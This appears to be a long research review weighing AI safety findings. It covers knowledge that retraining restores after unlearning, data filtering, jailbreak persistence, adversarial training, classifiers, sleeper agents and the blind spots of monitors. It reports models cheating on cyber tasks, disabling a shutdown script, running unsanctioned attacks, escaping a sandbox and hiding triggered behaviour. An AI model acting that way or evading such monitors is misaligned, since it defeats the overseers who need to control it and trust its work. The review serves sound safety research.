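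The questions had four options, so a model with no knowledge of the answers would still score about 25 per cent by guessing. If the original model scores 80 per cent, the lowest recovery rate to expect is therefore about 31 per cent, and a rate slightly above that can mean that little knowledge is left. Unlearning did well in one case. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birthdays of invented people, then tried three methods of unlearning them, two of which had recovery rates below 35 per cent. Knowledge from fine-tuning seems to be easier to remove, so benchmarks that first teach a model some facts and then erase them can make unlearning look better than it is.

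In a control test, a model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2 per cent after retraining, so the retraining itself taught it little about the held-out ones. The historical facts may be slightly easier than the birthdays to guess from one another, but hardly enough to explain a rate of 88 per cent.

A high recovery rate shows that a method hid the information, but a low rate doesn't prove removal, since each fact might be hidden in a different place. The test also works only for separate facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

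### Evidence from other methods and models

Other groups found the same weakness in different ways. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Cooper Stickland, 2024) reported that rephrasing a question could raise accuracy more than tenfold, and that training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes work by Łucki and colleagues in which ten unrelated examples were enough to restore most of an RMU model's hazardous abilities. They concluded that unlearning is about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training.

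Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why a model's answers aren't enough to tell whether knowledge has been removed. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically in both languages. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. Models that behave alike can therefore store different knowledge, depending on the weights they started from.

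The evidence against current unlearning methods is strong, because several teams reached the same conclusion using different methods, models and ways of recovering the knowledge. It is harder to say which method is least bad. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open models under nine kinds of tampering, notes that earlier studies used different attacks and measures. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* finds that one popular benchmark checks for side effects mostly with questions far from the forgotten subject, and that methods that only suppress outputs can look successful.

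### Filtering the training data

Deeb and Roger called it impractical to filter the training data and train again. A year later, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, showed that filtering takes little computing if a developer does it before training. They scanned the data for terms linked to biological threats and, in one version, passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text.

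The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered model on general benchmarks, and they withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. One other method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on harmful subjects. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

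These results are less reassuring in absolute terms, because the retraining took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run many more, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Good data may be the greater obstacle. The benchmark and datasets behind this experiment cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That might stop an amateur, but a well-funded group could pay for it.

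Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and such a passage together. Filtering seems to work less well against tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise facts from a small number of documents. This is another reason to doubt that removing stories about villains would prevent emergent misalignment.

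*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. It used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The effect grew with model size. Small models improve on any subject mainly by learning general features of language, whereas larger models learn more of the subject's specifics, which filtering removes.

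The figure of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, not how hard it would be to teach it medicine later. When retrained to match an unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text as an RMU model did, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, but on a narrower subject and against different safeguards.

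Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology and had no visible effect on more distant subjects. It didn't make the model harder to control either. After refusal training, the version with medical words removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more harmless requests. The document-filtered model refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. (To label the words, Rathi and Radford started with one of DeepMind's sparse autoencoders, then trained a cheaper classifier on the labels.)

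### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Some developers discover a problem only after training, when filtering is no longer cheap. Lee and colleagues offer them an intermediate option based on distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. They first unlearn the dangerous subject, then damage a copy of the model by mixing its weights with random noise N:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN.

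They then train the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model. A larger α destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the copy then needs more training to repair. β sets the strength of the noise.

In small models, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering did. It used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing needed for retraining from scratch and needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the data. The results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, a real pre-trained model. Relearning became slower, but the score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88 per cent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the small amount of training they could do. They may be right, but testing this would take a larger experiment.

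A saving of 20 to 40 per cent is modest. But developers already distil large models into smaller ones to reduce running costs, and applying unlearning to the large model first would add little expense. An unlearning method that fails as a safeguard by itself could still be useful as a step before distillation.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier in "Deep Ignorance" is set to catch 98 per cent of hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. Setting it to flag fewer documents would let more hazardous text through.

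Shilov and colleagues instead reserve a few parts of the network for the dangerous subject. Texts labelled dangerous can change only those parts, and the model learns from safe texts with those parts switched off. Unlabelled texts can change the whole network. After training, the developers set the reserved parts to zero. The method tolerates missing labels because the reserved parts, once specialised, absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled dangerous texts. In a model trained on Wikipedia, restoring the removed biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering.

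In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a separate module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, so that one training run can produce versions with different combinations of knowledge. When only half of the data had labels, their model without the relevant modules predicted text on the sensitive subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering. Even at 60 per cent, the model is far from ignorant of these subjects, although in small models much of this performance comes from general language ability.

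Their retraining test was also mild, using about half a million tokens for models of every size. The test was therefore weakest for the largest models in proportion to their training, which may account for some of the apparent improvement with scale. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training as an assistant would spread the knowledge back into the rest of the network. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports that such training did not spread it in a similar design, apparently because the model kept routing text on the dangerous subject to the removable parts.

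| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | Effect on other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | Under 1% of training compute | None found on general benchmarks |
| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | 1.8 billion | A small fraction of training compute | Slight loss in biology |
| Unlearning, then distillation (Lee and colleagues) | 2 billion | 60–80% of retraining, at the strongest setting | General score 4.88% lower in the largest model |
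| Reserved parts (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | About 6% more compute | Smaller loss than filtering for the same amount of forgetting |
| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion | A fifth of the cost of training five filtered models | Close to an ordinary model |

Nobody has published tests of these methods in a model near the current frontier, where dangerous and useful knowledge may be harder to separate.

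### Released weights and served models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, and the developer can't recall the copies. Relearning is therefore the right test for these models, and a method that fails it should not count as a safeguard by itself. Filtering and removable parts should get higher priority, and unlearning in finished weights should get lower priority, except when it is used before distillation or as an extra layer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that current safeguards typically fail across the full range of possible modifications, and that developers should test for the worst case before release. If a model would be dangerous in the hands of someone willing to spend tens of thousands of dollars retraining it, filtering alone is a poor reason to release it.

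Users who can reach a model only through an interface can't change its weights unless the developer offers fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. Without fine-tuning, suppressing knowledge may be enough, particularly when classifiers also check requests and answers. Deeb and Roger accept that safety doesn't strictly require removal, but point out that it is hard to know when suppression is strong enough, because nobody can try every jailbreak. For these models, the relearning results should lower the priority of unlearning only a little, and researchers should judge whether suppression is enough by testing through the interface.

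Removal still has some advantages for served models. It protects against misuse if someone steals the weights, and it supports a simpler safety argument, since a model can't output information it never learned. Researchers with a legitimate need could use a version with the relevant module switched on. Alternatively, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a restricted database only when it works for trusted users.

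### Who moved and who kept refining

O'Brien and colleagues say they shifted their focus from interventions after training to interventions before it, partly because of the long record of failed safeguards. Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, had worked on unlearning and its evaluation, so this is a fairly clear case of a researcher responding to negative results. Lee's co-author Addie Foote later worked on removable modules. Alex Cloud's move is weaker evidence of such a response, because he had already proposed an early version of the idea in 2024.

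Anthropic researchers contributed to the work on token filtering, reserved parts and modules, all within about eight months. Shilov and colleagues also list OpenAI, Meta and Google among the developers that filter pre-training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked, so it is hard to judge how seriously they do it.

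Meanwhile, many researchers kept refining unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a method designed to survive retraining, and *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) specifies what a model should keep and tries to make it forget the rest. This work may be a reasonable response to the relearning results. The first method addresses them directly, and some people want unlearning for privacy or copyright reasons, in which case there may be nobody trying to retrain the model.

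The labels for research agendas make it harder to measure whether researchers have changed approach. Arb Research's survey lists unlearning, data filtering and tamper-resistance as separate agendas, but its description of unlearning includes interventions during pre-training. Someone could switch from working on finished models to building models with removable parts and still count as an unlearning researcher. Shifts among funders are hard to track for the same reason. The survey names Coefficient Giving and the UK's AI Security Institute among the supporters of unlearning, and the institute also helped to produce "Deep Ignorance".

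Developers who release their weights have the most reason to act on these findings, but there is little sign that most have. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

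## Jailbreaks: what persistent vulnerability says about adversarial training

Refusal training is the usual alternative to removing dangerous knowledge, but after years of work, skilled testers still find jailbreaks that get around it. One standard remedy is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail, train it to behave well on them, and repeat. Alignment researchers hoped to use the same method on models that almost always behave well but on rare occasions behave catastrophically. If the method can't stop jailbreaks, it may not stop rare catastrophes either, though that inference is weaker than it looks.

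### The loop and the hope behind it

Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss. An input that turns up once in a billion times adds almost nothing to the average, so training puts little pressure on what the model does there. Adversarial training aims at the worst case:

min_θ max_x L(θ, x),

where θ is the model's weights, x is an input and L measures how badly the model behaves on that input. Nobody can search all possible inputs for the maximum. In practice developers train on the worst inputs they have found, so the result is only as good as the search.

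Random testing is a poor substitute for deliberately searching for failures. After n independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence). Showing that a model fails less than once in a million tries therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. At that rate, a company whose agents take ten million actions a day could see up to ten failures daily.

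### Redwood's attempt in 2022

Redwood Research tested adversarial training on a deliberately simple task (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). The researchers had a language model continue short pieces of fan fiction, and trained a classifier to block any continuation that described a character being injured. An injury the classifier missed stood in for a catastrophe.

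The researchers started with 166,210 labelled examples and ran three rounds of attack. In the first, contractors wrote examples that fooled the classifier. In the second, a language model paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors wrote more with software that suggested edits. After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier, replacing old examples with the new ones to keep the amount of data the same.

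After adversarial training, the contractors needed about twice as long to fool the classifier, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the software and 44 instead of 20 without it. On ordinary text, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. The miss rate was this low partly because the classifier rejected passages readily, including about a quarter of the harmless ones.

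Redwood had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. The team later said that the system had fallen well short of this and that their first announcement had been too positive. A staff member using the editing software produced a blatant failure in about 40 minutes. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style, which would not help against other kinds of failure.

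The team didn't think it had shown that adversarial training fails, though. Its classifier was small, the team retrained it too rarely, and most of the contractors' examples were borderline. The project is weak evidence against the method and better evidence that robustness is hard to achieve.

### Training that hides a behaviour

A second result is more worrying for alignment. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that in the "sleeper agents" work by Hubinger and colleagues, models trained to misbehave in response to a trigger could keep doing so after standard safety training. It also reports that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger better and so hide the behaviour.

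In such a case, the loop makes the evidence less reliable, because developers who don't know the trigger see fewer and fewer failures and conclude that the model has improved. Redwood suspected that its classifier had a milder form of the same problem, in which the model learns what the searchers' inputs look like.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour, so the experiment ranks near the bottom of their own scale of realism and can't show how often a goal learned in ordinary training would survive the same treatment.

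### How long a jailbreak takes now

The most dangerous jailbreaks are universal ones, in which a single strategy works on most harmful requests of a given kind. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried.

Jailbreaking now takes more effort in some areas. In tests of biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, which could be done with a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours to break the second, which required a new attack. Two systems are too few to show a trend, and biological misuse is among the most heavily defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the institute's red team (the staff who play the attacker), gives times for the latest models of about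 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the developer.

AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much developers spend on defences. In data from a public attack competition, more capable models were hardly more robust, with capability accounting for less than 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This is evidence against the hope that models will become hard to jailbreak simply by understanding requests better.

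Results from 2026 are similar. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. In May, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

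The results of one test look much better for two developers. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a non-profit research group, describes running 1,500 attacks against each of four models. The attacks, which combined public techniques, produced 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They produced none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200 of searching.

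Yet AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, a few within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's documentation. AISI had much more access to the system than an ordinary user has. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI tried known techniques, while AISI's experts could invent new ones. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". A clean result on a test of published attacks is evidence only about that kind of attack, and a developer who trains against them should expect to pass.

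### What classifiers add and what they cost

Anthropic responded to jailbreaks by putting separate classifiers around the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained one classifier to read users' requests and another to read the model's answers. By Anthropic's figures, 86 per cent of a set of jailbreak attempts succeeded when the model had only its own safety training, and 4.4 per cent succeeded with the classifiers added.

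The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and caused the system to refuse an additional 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic. More than 3,000 hours of attacks on an early, stricter version produced no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic says participants in a bounty programme did find one.

The comparison between 14 and 95 per cent doesn't quite show that guarding a model works far better than hardening it, because Sharma and colleagues didn't put the same effort into training the model itself. They also generated new attacks automatically and trained the classifiers on them, which is much of the adversarial training loop. Anthropic applied this training to a guard rather than to the model, and Redwood's 2022 classifier was a guard of this kind too. A guard has one narrow task, and developers can retrain it without changing the model or risking its other abilities.

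*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three newer designs. The first uses a single classifier that evaluates the answer together with the request. The second uses a small classifier to screen everything and pass suspicious cases to a larger one. The third screens with a linear probe, which takes very little compute, and also counts the probe's score in the final decision. Paid testers attacked all three with a set of eight forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as serious if it drew answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

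| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers (older design) | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

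The clearest result is the saving in computing. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1 per cent to the computing needed to run the model, so the extra computing is no longer much of a reason to leave a model unguarded. Most of the fall in refusals that the company advertises, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, came from something other than the new designs. The table shows that the older design, as the team rebuilt it for these tests, already refused only 0.073 per cent.

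The gain in robustness is less certain than the rates suggest. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks. If attempts were independent, that same rate would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The three newer designs together had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts. This is better evidence of an improvement, although the questions and payments changed between tests.

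No paid tester found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. None did for the two-stage system either, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system may be better, but the paid testers' failure to break it so far doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks there either.

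A successful jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate. In tests of two jailbreaks, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one and 32.3 per cent under the other. The difference between the two results is a reason to expect that other jailbreaks will reduce accuracy less.

### Does the inference carry over to alignment?

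Certifying a model as aligned would mean claiming that no input it might receive leads it to do something catastrophic. A single counterexample refutes that claim. Testers keep finding jailbreaks, which are counterexamples to a much easier version of the claim, in which developers know exactly what behaviour they want to prevent and have trained against it for years. If training can't stop testers from eliciting a known failure, a failed search for an unknown one is weak evidence that the model is safe.

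Rare failures can also happen without an attacker. A scheming model could behave well until it had a real opportunity, such as unsupervised access to its own weights. That opportunity would work like a trigger, and testers may be unable to fake it convincingly. The sleeper agents result is more directly relevant here than any jailbreak, because it concerns a behaviour that is already in the model and appears only on a cue.

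But jailbreaks differ from misalignment, because a jailbreaker tries thousands of strange inputs and keeps the one that works. Ordinary users don't do this, so a model that fails only under this kind of search could be very safe in normal use. Redwood's classifier, for example, missed fewer than one injury in a thousand in ordinary text, but someone trying to fool it could do so within half an hour.

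Redwood's researchers also noted that their classifier often failed because it didn't understand that a passage involved an injury. The catastrophes that alignment researchers fear, such as an AI system hacking its own data centre and feeding false readings to the operators, take great skill. A model able to do that would presumably know what it was doing, they argued, so training would only have to teach it to refrain. Some jailbreaks also work because a model fails to recognise what someone is asking for, and these provide little evidence about its aims.

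There is some evidence that training or instructions can easily remove a model's own tendencies. Training on about 120 good examples largely repaired OpenAI's misaligned models, and a clearer instruction stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from disabling its shutdown script. But in both cases, the researchers already knew about the problem and could test whether it was gone.

Tests without an attacker are less encouraging. AISI gave five recent models cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules and counted how often they tried to cheat. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. The rates for two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were 11.4 and 12.6 per cent. With 475 runs, the margin of error on GPT-5.4's figure is about 3 points either way, so there is no clear improvement across the three OpenAI models. In September 2026 AISI reported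 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

These results show that models can misbehave without anyone tricking them. They don't show that the behaviour persists despite training, because it isn't clear how hard the developers had tried to train it away, and offensive cyber tasks may elicit more of it than other tasks do. Researchers could test this directly by training a model not to cheat on some kinds of task, then measuring how much it cheats on kinds it has never seen, with and without people trying to elicit cheating.

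On present evidence, jailbreaks strongly support the conclusion that good behaviour after training does not prove a model will behave well on every input. They are poor evidence of how often a model will misbehave when no one is trying to make it, which has to be measured separately.

### What should go down and what should go up

Developers should rely less on training as the only defence against a worst case. They should not cut adversarial training by nearly as much, since each round can make failures rarer and harder to find. In a safety argument, adversarial training could support a claim that testers can check, such as "an expert needs at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak", but not the claim that no universal jailbreak exists.

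Separate classifiers deserve more effort as a defense against misuse, where they have cut successful attacks by a large factor with little overhead. They also help because different safeguards make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with an outside classifier's scores than two outside classifiers' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers.

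It is less clear how much guards would help against a misaligned model. Anthropic's classifiers look for a few well-defined subjects, whereas sabotage could look like ordinary work. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could adapt the classifiers to misalignment by rewriting the list of forbidden content, but they tested them on weapons content. AISI has tried to detect sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Probes worked well on small models, but on a larger model doing a more complex task with outside tools, both the probe and a monitor that read the model's output became less accurate. So more people should research monitoring, but developers should be slow to rely on it.

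Training against internal representations is, in theory, the best answer to sleeper agents. In latent adversarial training, researchers disturb a model's activations until it misbehaves, then train it to behave well despite the disturbance. This may let them reach a hidden behaviour without finding the input that triggers it. Cunningham and colleagues list this method and short-circuiting (the circuit breaking that O'Brien and colleagues found easy to undo by retraining) among related approaches, but do not compare them with their own classifiers. These methods merit more research, but there is still little basis for depending on the results. Developers would also have to keep some probes out of training, because a model trained against a probe may learn to pass it without changing its behaviour.

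A laboratory could specify in advance how the result of a test would change its priorities. One team would plant a behaviour behind a secret trigger in a set of models, and a second team would try to remove it with the best available training, without knowing the trigger. The first team would then use the trigger to check whether the behaviour remained. If it had disappeared from, say, nine models out of ten, training would deserve much more weight in safety arguments. If it usually survived, the laboratory would move part of the second team to monitoring.

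### From hardening models to guarding them

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of more than 100 people working full-time are developing safeguards that run alongside a model. As the review describes it, this work accepts that "the core model has vulnerabilities" and aims to prevent harm anyway.

Redwood is the clearest case of an organisation leaving adversarial training. After the 2022 project, its team was still excited about the method and moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check. Redwood later largely dropped the work for other agendas, including interpretability. The project's disappointing result probably contributed, but Redwood also changed direction often in those years and lost staff.

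Large developers have added more safeguards around their models, but they still train the models themselves to resist jailbreaks. AISI credits recent progress to several layers of defense, including new safety training at OpenAI, Anthropic's classifiers and faster repair of jailbreaks once someone finds them. Cunningham and colleagues list training models to resist disguised requests as future work. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 says the company spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, and that it still reproduces, fixes and retests reported ones after release. This is the same cycle of finding and fixing attacks as in earlier adversarial training, on a huge scale, but it now continues after release and the fixes can be made anywhere in the system.

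The industry has also begun to grade and manage jailbreaks. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has published a common method for rating the severity of jailbreaks that get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards.

None of this shows that findings about adversarial training led anyone to switch from one agenda to the other. Sharma and colleagues say they did their work under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public commitments on dangerous capabilities, which required it to reduce the risk of misuse as its models improved. That commitment would have required better safeguards whether or not anyone had drawn a lesson for alignment from Redwood's classifier or from sleeper agents.

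## How the seven findings bear on one another

A laboratory has to act on all seven findings with one budget. In the table, "strength" means how well a finding supports the change in priorities, and this support can be weak even when the experiments are sound.

| Finding | Raises | Lowers | Strength of the inference | Result that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders lose to linear probes at detecting harmful requests | Probes, model diffing | Basic research on sparse autoencoders | Strong for known properties, weak for unknown ones | Sparse autoencoders beat well-tuned simple methods on several practical tasks |
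| Narrow training on bad examples can cause broad misbehaviour | Study of generalization, checks on training data | Confidence in narrow behavioural tests | Strong that it happens, moderate for the persona account | The effect almost never follows from realistic training |
| Weak-to-strong training and debate help on some tasks | Independent critics, tests on reward modelling | Long debates over finished answers | Moderate | Extra rounds of debate help, or better critics don't |
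| Models sometimes detect concepts planted in their activations | Audits that use self-reports as leads, tests of those reports | Treating statements about welfare as evidence | Moderate for leads, weak for hidden goals | Self-reports fail on goals learned in ordinary training |
| Models' stated preferences depend on the format and predict behaviour poorly | Reward design | Editing a model's utilities | Moderate now, weak for later systems | Fitted preferences predict behaviour in unrelated tasks |
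| Retraining restores "unlearned" knowledge | Data filtering, removable modules | Unlearning in finished weights | Strong for open-weight models, weak for served ones | An unlearning method withstands retraining as well as filtering does |
| Skilled testers still find jailbreaks | Separate classifiers, monitoring | Training as the only defence | Strong for misuse, weak for misalignment | Blind tests show that training removes most planted triggers |

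### Shared winners and shared evidence

Probes, monitoring and the study of generalization each have support from more than one finding, but treating those findings as independent would overstate the case for them. Suppose someone thinks an agenda has a 50 per cent chance of being worthwhile, and two findings are each three times as likely if it is worthwhile as if it is not. Together they raise the chance to 90 per cent if they are independent, but only to 75 per cent if both reflect the same quirk of the same model, because the second then adds no evidence.

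Google DeepMind tested probes on Gemma and Anthropic tested them on Claude, so the evidence for probes doesn't depend on one company or model. But both companies were looking for well-defined harmful requests, so their results provide little evidence about whether a probe could catch a model that quietly sabotages its work.

OpenAI's recent experience is closer to that problem. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a monitoring system that uses activation probes first, then models that review reasoning and actions. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack through it, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, the system flagged a new escape within 15 minutes. This is better evidence, because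 OpenAI already knew about the Hugging Face attack when it expanded the system, but it doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

Researchers used GPT-4o in three of the seven cases: the original work on emergent misalignment, the best-known exchange rates between lives, and tests of whether models can predict themselves. An oddity in how OpenAI trained GPT-4o could therefore have affected all three. Replications in other models have reduced this worry most for emergent misalignment.

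Some of the findings may also share a cause, which is that further training changes a model's behavior more easily than it changes what the model has stored. This would help explain why unlearned facts return, why jailbreaks bring out answers a model was trained to refuse, why a little further training could repair a misaligned model, and why a strong student can outperform its weak supervisor. Having four groups of experiments makes the shared cause more credible, but together they still count as only one reason to study generalization. If much heavier reinforcement learning changed models more deeply, all four results might weaken together.

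### Where the findings pull apart

The persona experiments suggest that a model's traits are linked, while the preference experiments suggest that its stated values are unstable. Both can be true, because several kinds of bad behaviour can become more likely together, as they do in emergent misalignment, even if the model has no complete and consistent ranking of outcomes. If this is right, researchers who want to change a model's values should work on broad traits before individual utilities. They should also measure the result by the model's behaviour, because some of the misaligned models described themselves as aligned.

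One experiment could test both accounts. Researchers would fit utilities to a model before and after training it on bad advice, with and without a neutral option, and record its behaviour on unrelated tasks. If the utilities moved in a consistent direction that predicted the new behaviour, preferences would look like part of the persona, and editing preferences would become more attractive. If behaviour changed while the utilities only became noisier, the case for utility control would be even weaker.

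The first row lowers the priority of sparse autoencoders, but emergent misalignment makes it more valuable to look for problems nobody has named, which is what sparse autoencoders are most useful for. A funder who acted only on the first row would cut their funding too much.

### Why a portfolio can be less diversified than it looks

Laboratories often justify working on many methods as defence in depth, or stacking safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this depends heavily on the safeguards failing under different conditions. Ten methods that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated.

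Methods whose failures are only partly correlated can still all fail together. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a condition that defeats all ten methods, which otherwise fail independently. The total risk is then about 2 per cent. An eleventh method with the same weakness would leave the risk at about 2 per cent, however reliable it is otherwise, while a mediocre method that works half the time under that condition would cut it to 1 per cent. Dung and Mai would therefore often put research effort into a less reliable method that fails differently.

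They compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- a high cost of using the method
- extreme or sudden gains in capability
- deception that emerges early in training
- collusion between AI systems
- emergent misalignment
- tasks that are as hard to judge as to do
- dangerous generalization from alignment training

Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and weak-to-strong generalization all add little to the cost of current training. They are vulnerable to every other condition on the list, except that training on human ratings is not vulnerable to collusion. A laboratory that used all three would therefore have little more protection against the five conditions that affect all three than a laboratory that used only one.

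Dung and Mai are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, which reads and alters the directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts. They think the combination would leave only dangerous generalization unaddressed, though they have some doubt about what debate would cost.

Later experiments make that combination look less complete. Dung and Mai expect representation engineering to guard against emergent misalignment, but Nadaf found that removing the persona directions after training only partly worked. They expect debate to expose deceptive models because of formal proofs, but the critics in Elasky and colleagues' successful debates had no reason to deceive. Dung and Mai's ratings are also rough. In their table, they rule out deception and collusion as weaknesses of iterated amplification, in which people divide a task into parts for AI systems,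 but in the text they allow for both. They call the analysis exploratory, and it is more useful as a method than as a ranking.

They left monitoring out of the comparison but thought it promising because it works differently from training. Monitors can also share weaknesses, particularly when one model monitors a closely related one. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 per cent of the records where GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. When it could also read GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning, it missed 51 per cent. The institute warns that models from one family may have similar blind spots. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the result or give the number of records, so something else could be the cause, such as a persuasive excuse in the reasoning.

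### How the case for reading a model's reasoning weakened

That result is awkward because several shifts in the table had made the same method, reading a model's chain of thought, more attractive. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and reading it takes little effort and needs no access to activations. DeepMind's interpretability team turned to this method after moving away from sparse autoencoders, and METR used it to work out what the Hugging Face attackers wanted.

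*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning might work. The first is that a model needs to write its reasoning down on hard tasks. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model has to write out a long enough series of steps as text and read it back in. The second is that models tend to write their reasoning down on easier tasks too, though they don't have to.

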